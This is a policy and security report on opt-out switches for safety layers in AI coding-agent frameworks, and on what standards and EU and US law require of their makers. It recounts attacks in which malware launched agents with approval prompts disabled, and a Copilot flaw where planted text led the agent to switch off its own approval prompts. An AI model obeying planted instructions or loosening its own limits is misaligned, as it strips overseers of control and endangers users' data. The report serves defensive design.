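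Claude Code takes a narrower approach with the variable that removes its last deletion prompt. If it can't read the organisation's managed settings, it ignores the variable and keeps the prompt. The developer can keep working and loses only the most dangerous option. This is a good model for maintainers who worry about locking people out, because it disables only the opt-outs that the missing policy might have forbidden.

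Somebody could edit a stored copy of the policy, so Codex signs it with a key built into the program. A developers' note in *cloud requirements* (2026) says the signature is meant to stop "unsophisticated tampering". It places determined circumvention outside the threat model, since anyone could compile Codex without the checks. That fairly describes what a lock in open-source software can do against a developer. But an agent that could write to the stored copy could also find the key in the public code and sign its own changes, so the sandbox has to stop the agent from editing the copy.

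Codex fetches a company's cloud requirements only when the developer signs in with the company's account, so they don't apply to a personal account even when everything is working. To prevent this, OpenAI makes its own employees sign in through the company's workspace. It also combines the cloud requirements with device-management settings and files on each machine. Other companies should likewise put the two or three rules they care about most on each machine as well as in the cloud, so that those rules still apply when the cloud copy is missing.

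### Three cases in which somebody else used the switch

In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects. According to the maintainers' security advisory, the code searched developers' computers for credentials and posted them in public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts. It also looked for installed coding agents, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and started them with approval prompts switched off to help find sensitive files. The developers had never chosen to run an agent without these prompts, but any program on their machines could switch them off.

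A month earlier, someone had slipped code into a release of Amazon Q's extension for the editor VS Code. It was meant to start Amazon's coding agent with approvals off and tell it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The attack failed only because the attacker made a mistake. Amazon's security bulletin says a syntax error kept the code from running.

The Copilot case is different because the agent itself would have switched the layer off. Copilot's agent in VS Code could change the project's settings file without asking, and one setting in that file approved every later tool call. Text planted in a project or web page could therefore lead the agent to turn off its own approval prompts and then run commands. Researchers demonstrated and reported the flaw, and Microsoft knew of no victims when it published the fix in August 2025 (CVE-2025-53773).

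The narrow rule would have prevented the Copilot flaw but not the Nx or Amazon Q attacks, where the attacker's program already ran with the developer's rights and could start an agent with any settings. A warning screen wouldn't have helped much either, since Claude Code doesn't show its warning about bypass mode in runs without a person present.

An administrator lock would have stopped the Nx code from starting Claude Code in bypass mode. The benefit would have been modest, because the malicious code also searched the disk itself. But an agent can recognise a valuable file that a simple search would miss, and it may have connections to email or cloud services that the attacker's program lacks. As agents gain more of these connections, attackers can do more with a bypass mode that isn't locked.

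These three cases show that a maintainer shouldn't treat the use of an opt-out as proof that the developer wanted it, but they are too few to show how often developers opt out without wanting to.

### Designing an opt-out that has to exist

Developers have good reasons to turn off some layers, such as when they run an agent overnight in a disposable virtual machine. The maintainer has to let them do this without making it easy to turn a layer off by accident, forget to turn it back on, or turn it off on someone else's behalf. Most of the evidence for the usual methods comes from software other than agent frameworks, and some methods have hardly any evidence at all.

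Putting a warning in the setting's name is the easiest method and probably one of the weakest. Many Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode even though its flag contains the word "dangerously". Some of those developers were no doubt working in containers, where the mode is reasonable, and nobody has measured how many would have used it under a neutral name. A frightening name is still worth having because an auditor can search for it in scripts.

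A framework can block the route used in the Copilot flaw by accepting the switch only on the command line or in the environment where a person starts the program. Claude Code treats its variable for catastrophic deletions this way. It also ignores the variable in a copy of Claude Code that the agent starts from inside a session, though Anthropic warns against relying on that as a security boundary. Restricting the switch to launch does not stop malware from passing the flag itself, as the Nx attack showed. Claude Code is more lenient with ordinary bypass mode, which developers can make the default for every session through their own settings file.

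There is better evidence for limiting the opt-out to one session. The limit guards against developers forgetting to turn a layer back on, like the app developers who left certificate checks off after testing. Android's separate testing section seems to have reduced that problem. Codex's managed defaults similarly let a developer change a setting during a session, and Codex restores the organisation's value at the next start.

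Claude Code partly follows this approach. A developer can't enter bypass mode during a session that started without it enabled. But the bypass mode warning stops appearing once they accept it, and the acceptance never expires. Someone who accepted it in March for an experiment in a container will see no warning when they use bypass mode on their main laptop in October, if the container and laptop share a settings file.

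Visible reminders are common, but there is little evidence that they work. Claude Code shows "bypass permissions on" in its status bar and prints a line at start-up when the deletion variable is set. The browser studies found that a better warning can change what people do when they face a decision, but a status bar doesn't require a decision. Reminders also can't work if nobody sees them, and an application built on the Agent SDK may not display the start-up line, so deletions could run without a prompt or a notice.

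The reminder matters more when the controls make mistakes easy. In a Claude Code terminal, pressing Shift+Tab cycles through the permission modes. If a developer has enabled both bypass and auto mode, bypass comes first, so someone who stops one press before auto mode ends up with no reviewer, and only the status bar shows it. Maintainers should keep dangerous modes out of any control that people use by habit.

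When a session can last for days, an opt-out that expires at a set time gives more protection than one that lasts until the session ends. The developer might turn the prompts off for two hours, after which they return. No study has tested this on agents, though the app developers' forgetfulness suggests that it would help. Only the opt-out should expire; in Mozilla's case, the signing certificate that expired was part of the protection. A framework can restore the protection in the middle of a session. When an administrator forbids auto mode, recent versions of Claude Code take running sessions out of it, whereas earlier versions let them finish. For an overnight job, the developer should be able to set the expiry time at the start, so that the agent doesn't stall at midnight waiting for an answer.

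A log entry lets somebody find the opt-out later, as researchers could with the exceptions that Android developers declared in a file. OpenAI similarly advises administrators to compare developers' local settings with company policy periodically. The entry should record when and how the switch was set, since a flag typed by a person and one added by an installation script require different responses. Logging doesn't prevent an opt-out, however, and whether it deters anyone is unknown.

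Requiring a second person's approval is the only one of these methods that could stop a determined developer or a program acting in their name, provided the approval comes from a different account and machine. However, the evidence suggests that approvers may not look carefully. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and a manager who receives ten requests a day may do no better. A request that arrives once a month might get more attention, but nobody has tested that. Developers who work alone can't use this method.

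Companies can reduce the number of requests by approving exceptions for a type of situation rather than for each session. In Codex, an administrator can use groups to give looser rules to the team that works in disposable machines and keep stricter rules for everyone else. Codex can also loosen the sandbox rules based on a machine's name, but OpenAI warns that a matching name doesn't prove which machine it is. Groups are a safer basis for exceptions because they depend on accounts that the administrator controls.

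For most opt-outs, a maintainer can combine the low-effort methods in one switch that works only at start-up, lasts for one session, expires after a time the developer chooses and leaves an entry in the log. This takes a careful developer a few seconds a day. If the layer protects people outside the company, such as customers whose records the agent can delete, the organisation should be able to require a second person's approval as well. There is no good reason to build a switch that lets the agent change its own limits.

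## What security standards ask of framework makers

In May 2026, six national cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States also advised developers to prohibit agents from "modifying their own privileges" (Australian Signals Directorate, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026). Standards writers are much more reluctant to say that developers themselves shouldn't be able to remove a safety layer. Most make the weaker demand that defaults be safe.

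### Secure by default, or impossible to make insecure

A product is secure by default if it is safe before anyone changes a setting. Codex largely meets this standard because its sandbox is on from the start. Developers can still make such a product insecure unless its protections are fixed layers that they cannot remove, like Hermes's hardline list. Microsoft's Agent Framework neither turns approvals on by default nor prevents developers from removing them.

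The verb in a standard shows how strong a demand is. In European and international standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Internet standards usually use MUST and SHOULD in capitals, as defined in RFC 2119, a 1997 memo. An implementer may ignore a SHOULD for a valid reason, after weighing the consequences. ETSI, a European standards body, bars "must" from its standards except in quotations, so searching them for that word won't find the requirements.

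All the documents in this section are voluntary. Even a "shall" binds only organisations that claim to follow the standard or sign a contract that requires it, unless a law makes it binding more widely.

### CISA's loosening guides

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner organisations published the fullest official account of secure defaults, *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, in October 2023. It also applies to makers of AI software. CISA wants makers to take responsibility for what happens to their customers, not just offer them safety features. If attackers break in and an unused feature would have stopped them, the maker should say so and consider turning that feature on for everyone at no charge.

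CISA's reasoning is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's "shared responsibility". If an agent built with Microsoft's kit deleted a customer's records, Microsoft could point to its advice to require approval for tools that can do this. By CISA's reasoning, Microsoft should also ask whether its kit should have required approval by default.

Makers often publish a hardening guide, which lists the settings customers should change to make a product safe. CISA objects that many customers never find these guides or lack the expertise to follow them, and that attackers can read them as a list of weak points. It recommends that makers instead ship products with safe defaults and publish a "loosening guide" that explains which protections customers may remove and what each removal risks. An entry for Codex's `--yolo` might say that the flag removes both the approval prompts and the sandbox, so the agent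 can delete anything the user's account can delete. The entry could then suggest `--ask-for-approval never`, which stops the prompts but keeps the sandbox.

CISA wants a customer's senior executives to make these trade-offs. Most agent frameworks leave them to whoever types the command, often a developer with a failing build. An administrator lock is closer to what CISA wants, because the organisation decides first.

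In one sentence of the guidance, CISA comes close to asking for fixed layers: "Ideally, a setting should not exist", because every extra setting is another thing for users to understand. But it accepts that some configuration will be necessary and asks only for a safe default. Its advice on multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, is similar. CISA uses the word "mandate" for administrators in the heading, but in the text it asks makers to make multifactor authentication "opt-out rather than opt-in".

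CISA wants opting out of a protection to stay uncomfortable. It compares good warnings to a car's seat belt chime, which keeps sounding until the driver buckles up. It suggests that a product could make administrators acknowledge the missing protection at every login, or could disable some features until they restore it. Claude Code's bypass warning falls well short of this because it never returns once a user has accepted it. CISA also warns of alert fatigue, and Anthropic's experiment with testers suggests that a warning before every command would soon lose its effect. A reminder at the start of each session seems a reasonable compromise.

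Two of CISA's other requests fit agent frameworks well. It wants makers to provide good audit logs without extra charge or configuration, but Claude Code and Codex both leave log export off until somebody sets it up. It also wants them to study how customers use their products and publish anonymised results. Anthropic did something like this when it reported how many Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. Few framework makers have published comparable figures, and without them nobody can tell whether opting out is rare or normal.

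Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who ran the programme behind this guidance, were leaving the government, Cybersecurity Dive reported in April 2025, which put the programme's future in doubt. CISA's acting director told CyberScoop that the agency's commitment to the principles remained "steadfast", and a senior official later named secure design among its core duties, according to MeriTalk. But *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) described the agency in October as still recovering from major workforce cuts. In November, Lord and Zabierek launched their own software safety organisation, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*. They had helped persuade hundreds of companies to sign a voluntary pledge to build safer products. A framework maker can still use the 2023 guidance, but shouldn't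 count on CISA to check who follows it.

### NIST's framework for writing software

The Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers all kinds of software. One task for software makers in version 1.1, from 2022, is to define a secure baseline for every setting that affects security. The next task, which appears on a compliance website as The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-218 218-PW.9.2*, is to implement those defaults and "document each setting for software administrators". Both tasks are worded as instructions, but NIST presents the whole framework as recommendations.

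A maker could follow both tasks and still ship a setting that removes every layer, as long as the default is safe and the documentation explains the setting. The documentation is still useful, since NIST suggests that it cover how settings relate to one another, and an administrator needs to know this before locking only one of them.

*Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) is a draft revision published on 17 December 2025. According to NIST slides, it adds practices on continuous improvement and on reliable updates, and the final version was due by 31 March 2026. In April, NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page still listed the draft as the latest news. The attention to updates is welcome because an agent framework's defaults can change with a new release, as Claude Code's did in 2026.

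### ETSI's baseline for AI systems

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* sets requirements for AI systems in general. It doesn't mention agents, although New Business tells companies that it applies to agents too. ETSI adopted it as a European standard in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it.

ETSI's strongest provision for agents limits their permissions. Where an AI system interacts with other systems, developers and operators "shall" ensure that it gets only the permissions it needs to function, and they shall assess the risks. So an agent that tidies a project shouldn't hold a key that can delete cloud backups. The provision limits what the agent can do but doesn't require a check before each tool call.

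Developers or operators "should" build in the means for people to oversee the system. If they rely on that oversight to control a risk, they "shall" design, verify and maintain technical measures that make it work. A maker who cites approval prompts as the reason an agent is safe would therefore have to show that the prompts reduce the risk. That would be hard to show for a prompt on every command, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved.

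ETSI also requires threat modelling, a structured search for ways an attacker could misuse a product, whenever someone adds or changes a setting. This would apply to Claude Code's variable that removes the last deletion prompt. The maker could still add the variable, but would first have to consider who might set it and how. If Microsoft had done threat modelling for the Copilot setting that approved every later tool call, it might well have noticed that the agent could change the setting itself.

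The ETSI standard has gaps in protections that agents especially need. It doesn't address secure defaults or runtime sandboxing, though it does require separate, restricted environments for development. It requires operators to log system and user actions, so a framework could ship without logging and leave operators to add it. It recommends, but doesn't require, logging changes to system prompts and other model configuration.

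It is also unclear which role a framework maintainer has under this standard. ETSI defines a developer as anyone who creates or adapts an AI model or system, and a framework isn't quite either until someone connects a model. Its maintainer might count as a developer, or as the supplier of an outside component that the company using it has to assess. A maintainer who claims conformity should say which role the claim covers.

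### Guidance written for agents

The joint guidance of May 2026 deals with agents directly, but its instructions, though firmly worded, are only "recommended best practices". The most useful one for a framework maker is to check permissions at every action, because an agent that checks only at start-up may act on permission that no longer makes sense. In the agencies' example, a customer support agent connects to a third-party scheduling tool. An attacker takes over the tool and reaches customer accounts because the agent still relies on its earlier authorisation. To prevent this, the agencies want a central point, in effect a checkpoint, that decides on each action.

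In another example, an agent that installs software updates can write to most of the disk. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents no write access to logs and logging their actions by default.

The agencies' boldest recommendation is for "constraints and guardrails that agents cannot override", though developers could still change them. The agencies also want frameworks to reduce an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly, which few of the systems in Wang and colleagues' survey could do. They want agents to stop and refer uncertain situations to a person. For high-stakes actions, they recommend requiring a person's approval as well as agreement between several agents.

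The agencies undercut much of this by telling organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A coding agent with a shell on a developer's laptop can often reach passwords and customer data, but companies that already use such agents are unlikely to stop, so the technical recommendations will probably have more effect. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) followed up with advice on monitoring that includes ways to interrupt or halt an agent.

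OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. It introduces least agency, which extends the older rule of least privilege by limiting how much a program may do without asking as well as what it can reach. For example, an agent that tidies a project could list the folders it considers abandoned and leave a person to delete them. Often the simplest way to apply the idea is to give the agent no tool for deleting.

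Least agency is mainly a principle for application developers, because a framework maintainer doesn't know the agent's task. The maintainer can make the principle easy to follow by starting every agent with no tools and making the developer add each one. But OWASP's list is advice, and a developer can still lose most of the benefit by adding a general-purpose shell with one line of code.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, first published in January 2026, is also voluntary. It recommends limiting an agent's tools and access before deployment and requiring human approval at significant points, such as before irreversible actions. It also warns that people can come to trust automated systems too readily. This combination fits the evidence on permission prompts better than a general call for human oversight, because it saves people's attention for the few decisions that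 need it.

### The Model Context Protocol on consent

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to programs that supply extra tools. The introduction to its specification of 25 November 2025 states that agent applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". The page on tools is weaker, stating that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a tool call.

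The specification gives words like "must" and "should" their formal meaning only when they are in capitals. The "must" in the introduction is lowercase, so the only formal statement on consent to tool calls is the SHOULD. A product that runs tools overnight with nobody watching can therefore follow the protocol if its makers have a good reason.

The MCP specification acknowledges that the protocol can't enforce its own security principles. A server receives the same request to delete a file whether a person clicked "allow", a second model approved the call or nobody looked at it. Only the framework has that information, so stricter wording in the protocol would still depend on the framework's maker to enforce it.

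The Model Context Protocol specification says that applications MUST treat a server's labels for its own tools as untrusted unless the server is trusted. An agent application might use these labels, such as read-only or destructive, to decide which calls need a permission prompt, so a hostile server could avoid the prompt by labelling a deletion tool as harmless. The same principle applies to ignoring a stranger's project file that turns off permission prompts, and it inconveniences honest users very little.

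### How far NIST's agent initiative has got

NIST began its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The announcement describes work on industry-led standards, open protocols, and research into agents' security and identity. A month earlier, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) asked for evidence on how to measure and improve the security of agents. Pillsbury, a law firm, advised companies to reply because the resulting standards could influence what customers and regulators demand.

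In May, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) summarised the replies in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*. Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new threats, that security concerns hold back their use, and that established security practices still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to provide implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. The summary reports opinions, so a maintainer can't claim to comply with it.

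A NIST paper on agent identity, open for comment until 2 April, proposed a project to show how companies could identify agents and control what each may do. This could limit the damage from a bad tool call, which is greater when an agent uses a single broad credential. If each agent had its own identity, a storage service could refuse a deletion by a tidying agent while still allowing one by its owner.

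The control overlays may have more practical effect. NIST keeps a catalogue of security controls for US government systems, and an overlay selects and adapts controls for a particular use. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for five uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. Federal agencies already have to apply controls from the catalogue, so if an overlay called for protected logs, agencies could soon start asking suppliers about them.

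### What each document asks for, layer by layer

The table covers four documents that deal with particular layers. In the last row, "protected settings" means safeguards against someone or something weakening the other layers.

| Layer | CISA | ETSI | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission checks | Recommended, as narrow user privileges | Required: only the permissions the system needs. Human oversight recommended | Recommended, at every action | Recommended: a person able to deny calls |
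| Sandboxes | Recommended, as one of several defences | Silent on running systems | Recommended | Recommended for tool servers on the user's machine |
| Logs | Recommended, with no extra charge or set-up | Required of the operator | Recommended by default, where the agent can't write | Recommended |
| Protected settings | Recommended: few settings, safe from the start | Silent on locks. A log of configuration changes recommended | Recommended: agents can't change their own privileges | Required only for distrust of an unknown server's labels |

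None of these entries requires a safety layer that developers can't remove. The agencies' advice on agents' own privileges and MCP's rule on labels come closest, but they guard against the agent or an outsider rather than the developer.

### Why standards bodies avoid fixed layers

One likely reason is that CISA's guidance has to cover every kind of software, and ETSI's standard has to cover every AI system built on deep neural networks. Even among agent frameworks, a requirement that suits a finished agent could be unworkable in a developer kit.

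Standards writers also tend to leave decisions about risk to the organisation that runs the system. ETSI lets operators choose controls that fit their "corporate risk tolerance", taking cost into account. This is reasonable when the organisation bears the loss, but much less so when an agent deletes a customer's records, because the customer had no part in setting that tolerance. ETSI has a category for affected people outside the system, but it says only that developers and operators "should" support them during and after an incident.

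The field is also young, and the joint guidance describes the relevant standards as immature. Standards can take years to revise, so one that required a human to approve every shell command in 2024 would now be forcing makers to keep a layer that works badly. Companies that sell products with opt-outs also help write many standards and have little reason to vote for banning opt-outs, though this doesn't prove that they blocked anything.

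But standards bodies can write fixed layers when a tester can verify the result, as they did for certificate errors in HSTS.

Critics think that "should" demands too little of makers. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in April 2025 that people should treat MCP's SHOULDs on human oversight as MUSTs. RFC 2119 reserves its strongest words for cases where programs need them to work together or where behaviour could cause harm, and deleting a folder surely counts as harm. With a SHOULD, a maker can leave out a protection, give convenience as the reason and still claim to follow the standard.

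Willison is right about the ability to deny a call, and every framework could provide it through a deny rule and a stop control. But requiring a prompt for every call would be a mistake. Better candidates for a "shall" requirement are narrow statements about the framework itself that a tester can check, such as "the framework shall refuse a tool call when its permission check cannot run".

Buyers could put that sentence into their contracts without waiting for a standards body to write it. CISA encourages customers to make security demands part of their purchasing. A company could test compliance by making a permission hook crash on purpose. Claude Code would pass only if the developer had set `onFailure: "block"`.

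## What laws and bills ask of framework makers

Unlike a contract, a law can bind framework makers without their consent, including those who would rather leave every decision to developers. Three European Union laws could affect agent frameworks. None bans opt-outs in general, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires two opt-outs.

| Law | Applies from | Who has duties | Defaults | Opt-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
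| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for most duties | Whoever markets the software commercially | Must be secure | Allowed, and required for automatic updates and logs |
| AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Mainly the company that provides the finished system | No rule for frameworks | The finished system must keep human oversight and a way to stop it |
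| Product Liability Directive | Products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 | Makers of products and of their commercial components | No direct rule | No direct rule, though an unsafe design can support a claim |

### Which frameworks the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for software and hardware that can connect to a device or network. It covers products supplied in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity". The main duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops a product and markets it under their own name, even for free.

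A coding agent that people install, such as Claude Code or Codex, is probably such a product, but an agent that runs only on its maker's servers usually isn't. The Commission published guidance on the Act in July 2026, and Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that software counts as a product only if users receive it and can operate it on their side. A company could therefore have duties for its command-line agent and none for the same agent on a website. However, the Act does cover remote processing if the maker provides it and one of the product's functions depends on it. For Claude Code, this probably includes the model that reviews actions in auto mode, when Anthropic runs that model.

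Free software is harder to classify, because a maker can give away the code and earn money in other ways. The Act's explanatory recitals give the example of a free platform through which the maker sells other services. OpenAI gives away Codex's source code but sells access to the models that most people use with it, so it would struggle to argue that Codex isn't commercial. LangChain is a closer case, because developers can run its free kit without LangSmith, the tracing service it sells. According to Orrick, offering optional support, training or consultancy doesn't make free software commercial, and a regulator could reasonably decide either way about a tracing service.

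The European Union created lighter duties for open-source software stewards, which are organisations, such as foundations, that provide long-term support for free software intended for commercial use. A steward must write a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting in software it helps develop. It doesn't have to ship secure defaults, and the authorities can't fine it. According to Orrick, a company that sells one edition of an open-source product and gives away another has only a steward's duties for the free edition, and an individual who gives away a free edition has none.

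If a foundation took over a popular framework that runs every tool without approval, the Act would let the foundation keep that default. Responsibility would pass to companies that build commercial products on the framework, since they must make sure that outside components don't weaken the security of what they sell. This makes sense in principle because those companies know what their agents are for, but thousands of them would each have to discover the same missing check, as Android developers did when shared libraries turned off certificate checks.

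The Act applies to some forks. Someone who deletes Hermes's list of catastrophic commands and sells the modified copy becomes a manufacturer and is responsible for the copy's security, which is more than most open-source licences require. The Act places no duties on someone who only runs the copy at home.

### What the Act requires of defaults and settings

If the manufacturer's risk assessment shows that the requirement applies, the product must ship with a "secure by default configuration" and let users reset it to its original state. The reset would be useful for agents because a user could clear months of "always allow" answers in one step.

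The Act doesn't define a secure default for an agent. Official technical standards could define one, and the law presumes that makers who follow such standards comply. But Fermigier (2026) reported in *Cyber Resilience Act* in September that the EU had published none for this law. For now, makers have to justify their defaults with their own risk assessments.

Microsoft's Agent Framework would be a good test because its approvals are off by default. Microsoft could repeat its argument for shared responsibility. A regulator could answer that the risk assessment has to cover foreseeable use, including by developers who never read the advice on approvals. The regulator would have the stronger case if the tool were a shell tool that comes with a kit, and Microsoft would if it were a function the developer wrote. Cost would be a poor defence because, under the July guidance as Orrick summarises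 it, makers should measure risk against the level of security the law requires, not against their budget or their own tolerance for risk.

The Act allows an exception for products tailor-made for a particular purpose and a particular business customer, if the manufacturer and customer explicitly agree to different terms. A company that builds an overnight agent for one bank might use this exception to leave approval prompts off. The maker of a kit that anyone can download could not use the exception, even by adding a sentence to its standard licence.

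Users may still change a secure default, so a flag like `--yolo` can stay. The European Commission's March 2026 draft of the guidance comes closest to limiting opt-outs. In one example, a product can use either a secure network protocol or an older, weaker one. The maker should turn on the secure protocol by default and allow the weaker one "only where required for interoperability". By analogy, a framework maker would need a reason to let developers turn off a sandbox, such as supporting containers in which Bubblewrap can't start. But the example concerns network protocols, and even the final guidance is non-binding, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

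Besides the opt-out from logging, users must have an easy way to turn off automatic security updates. The rule on automatic updates covers finished agents but not kits meant mainly to be built into other products. Makers must also deliver security fixes separately from new features where technically feasible. That would help a company that wants a fix for Claude Code but isn't ready for a release that changes the default permission mode.

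The most valuable requirement for agents may be that products must protect their programs, commands and configuration against changes "not authorised by the user". The Copilot flaw, which let planted text lead the agent to switch off its own approval prompts, looks like a clear breach of this. The requirement comes close to a legal ban on agents loosening their own limits, but a user who chooses bypass mode has arguably authorised whatever the agent then writes to its settings.

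If an update adds an opt-out that raises the security risk in a way the maker's assessment didn't foresee, the law may also treat the new version as a new product that needs a fresh assessment. Claude Code's variable for removing the last deletion prompt could be such a change. Makers who release new versions every few days therefore have a reason to plan opt-outs in advance.

Under the Act, makers can assess most products themselves, but hypervisors, which run virtual machines, and some container software are listed as important products that need closer examination. A framework maker that also sells its sandbox as a separate product should check whether the list covers it.

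The reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms. A manufacturer now has 24 hours to warn the authorities after learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product. It is unclear whether this covers the misuse of opt-outs. The malicious Nx code used a documented feature to start coding agents with their permission prompts off, so a maker could argue that there was no vulnerability to report. If regulators accept that argument, they may never find out how often attackers use these opt-outs.

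A manufacturer that breaks the Act's main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also stops member states from adding their own cybersecurity conditions for selling the products it covers. France, for example, couldn't on its own require a permanent sandbox in every framework sold there, but a French ministry could still require one in the frameworks it buys.

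### Human oversight and component suppliers under the AI Act

The AI Act sorts systems by what people use them for. A general framework isn't high-risk merely because it can run a shell command. But a company that uses one to build an agent for ranking job applicants would be the provider of a high-risk system and would bear most of the duties. A business that adapts a general-purpose agent to such a use can also become a provider.

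Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The design must also help them stay aware that people tend to trust automated output too much. The Act requires confirmation by two people only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, and it doesn't require a person to approve every action.

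A provider needs a framework whose stop control halts the whole system safely. If pressing Stop ends one turn and leaves background agents running, as in the VS Code version of Claude Code, the provider can hardly claim that the system has halted. Stopping instantly isn't always safe. An agent stopped halfway through moving applicants' files might leave some of them in neither the old location nor the new one, so the framework should be able to finish or undo the current step. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for solving these problems, and the framework's maker can legally ship it without a stop control.

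Article 25(4) requires a provider and the supplier of a tool or component to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. A company that builds its recruitment agent on a proprietary framework could use this agreement to find out which of the framework's permission checks fail open.

The paragraph exempts suppliers who make their components public under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The provider can read an exempt component's code but can't demand that the supplier explain it. Under the AI Act's recitals, the open-source exceptions don't cover components that their makers monetise, including through paid support or a software platform. The Cyber Resilience Act is less strict about optional support, so a maker that sells it could be exempt under that law but not under the AI Act.

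Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as machinery, that already have their own safety laws. Older compliance guides may give the original date.

### What a removable safeguard could mean for a defect claim

The Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. The new version expressly treats software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

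The Directive would leave out much of the damage that agents do at work. Only individuals can claim, and they can do so for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for property or data used for professional purposes. If an agent deleted `old-project`, an owner who lost family photographs could have a claim, while a company that lost source code would have to rely on its contract or on other law. The Directive wouldn't cover a refund sent to the wrong customer either, because that is a purely financial loss.

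A court must decide whether the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect. It considers the design, the instructions, the foreseeable uses and any legal security requirements, which can include those of the Cyber Resilience Act. Letting developers turn off a safety layer isn't a defect in itself, but how the layer came to be off could matter a great deal.

| Why the check was off | What the parties could argue |
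|---|---|
| Nobody had turned it on | The product was unsafe as supplied. This is the hardest case for a framework maker |
| The application's developer turned it off | The finished product is defective. The framework's maker can reply that the fault is in the product's design, not in the component |
| The injured user turned it off | The user was partly to blame, so the court may reduce the compensation or refuse it. The user can reply that the switch was too easy to use by mistake |
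| An attacker turned it off | The attacker's part in the harm doesn't reduce the maker's liability if a defect also contributed |

These are readings of the Directive's text, which no court has yet applied to an agent. They suggest that an insecure default exposes a framework maker to more risk than a well-guarded opt-out. A warning name like `--dangerously-skip-permissions` may help the maker, but not conclusively, because according to the Directive's recitals, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

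Fixed layers carry a legal risk of their own. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, a court takes any failure to do so into account. A company that sold a checkpoint like Shield as "impossible to bypass" would have to meet the expectations that claim raised. Makers can limit this risk by stating accurately what a layer stops and what it misses.

The Directive doesn't apply to free software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the defects. The recitals also exclude "mere source code". The European Commission repeated this exclusion in a footnote to its March draft and concluded that makers can't be liable under the Directive for code itself, but a footnote in draft guidance on another law won't settle the point. Many Python frameworks are distributed as source code and run without compilation. It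 would be strange if they escaped a law that covered a compiled program doing the same job, so the exclusion more likely covers code as information, such as a listing in a textbook.

### Bills on agents and shutdown

Members of the US Congress introduced at least three bills in 2026 that concern agents or the power to stop AI systems. In June, Senator Mark Warner proposed a federal registry of trusted agents. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports that the bill would also make agents act like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first. A registry could reward makers for keeping protections on if agents without them were removed from the list. It would not fit developer kits well, because they are tools for building agents rather than agents themselves.

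The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

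Shutting down a model doesn't necessarily stop an agent that uses it. Without a model, the agent can't propose new tool calls, but a script it has already started to delete files will keep running, and only the framework or the operating system can stop it. A framework that can use several models might also switch to another company's.

In September, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), the bill is meant to create national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks. It bears more directly on frameworks, because a company can't find and stop its agents without records and a working shutdown control. Such standards could lead buyers to demand both, even if the legal duty fell on the network's owner.

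None of these aims would by itself stop a framework maker from shipping `--yolo`. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) objects that kill-switch proposals leave unclear who would act, what they would shut off and when they would be justified. An order to "shut down the agent" is similarly unclear, because it could mean stopping one task, every agent a company runs or the model behind thousands of agents.

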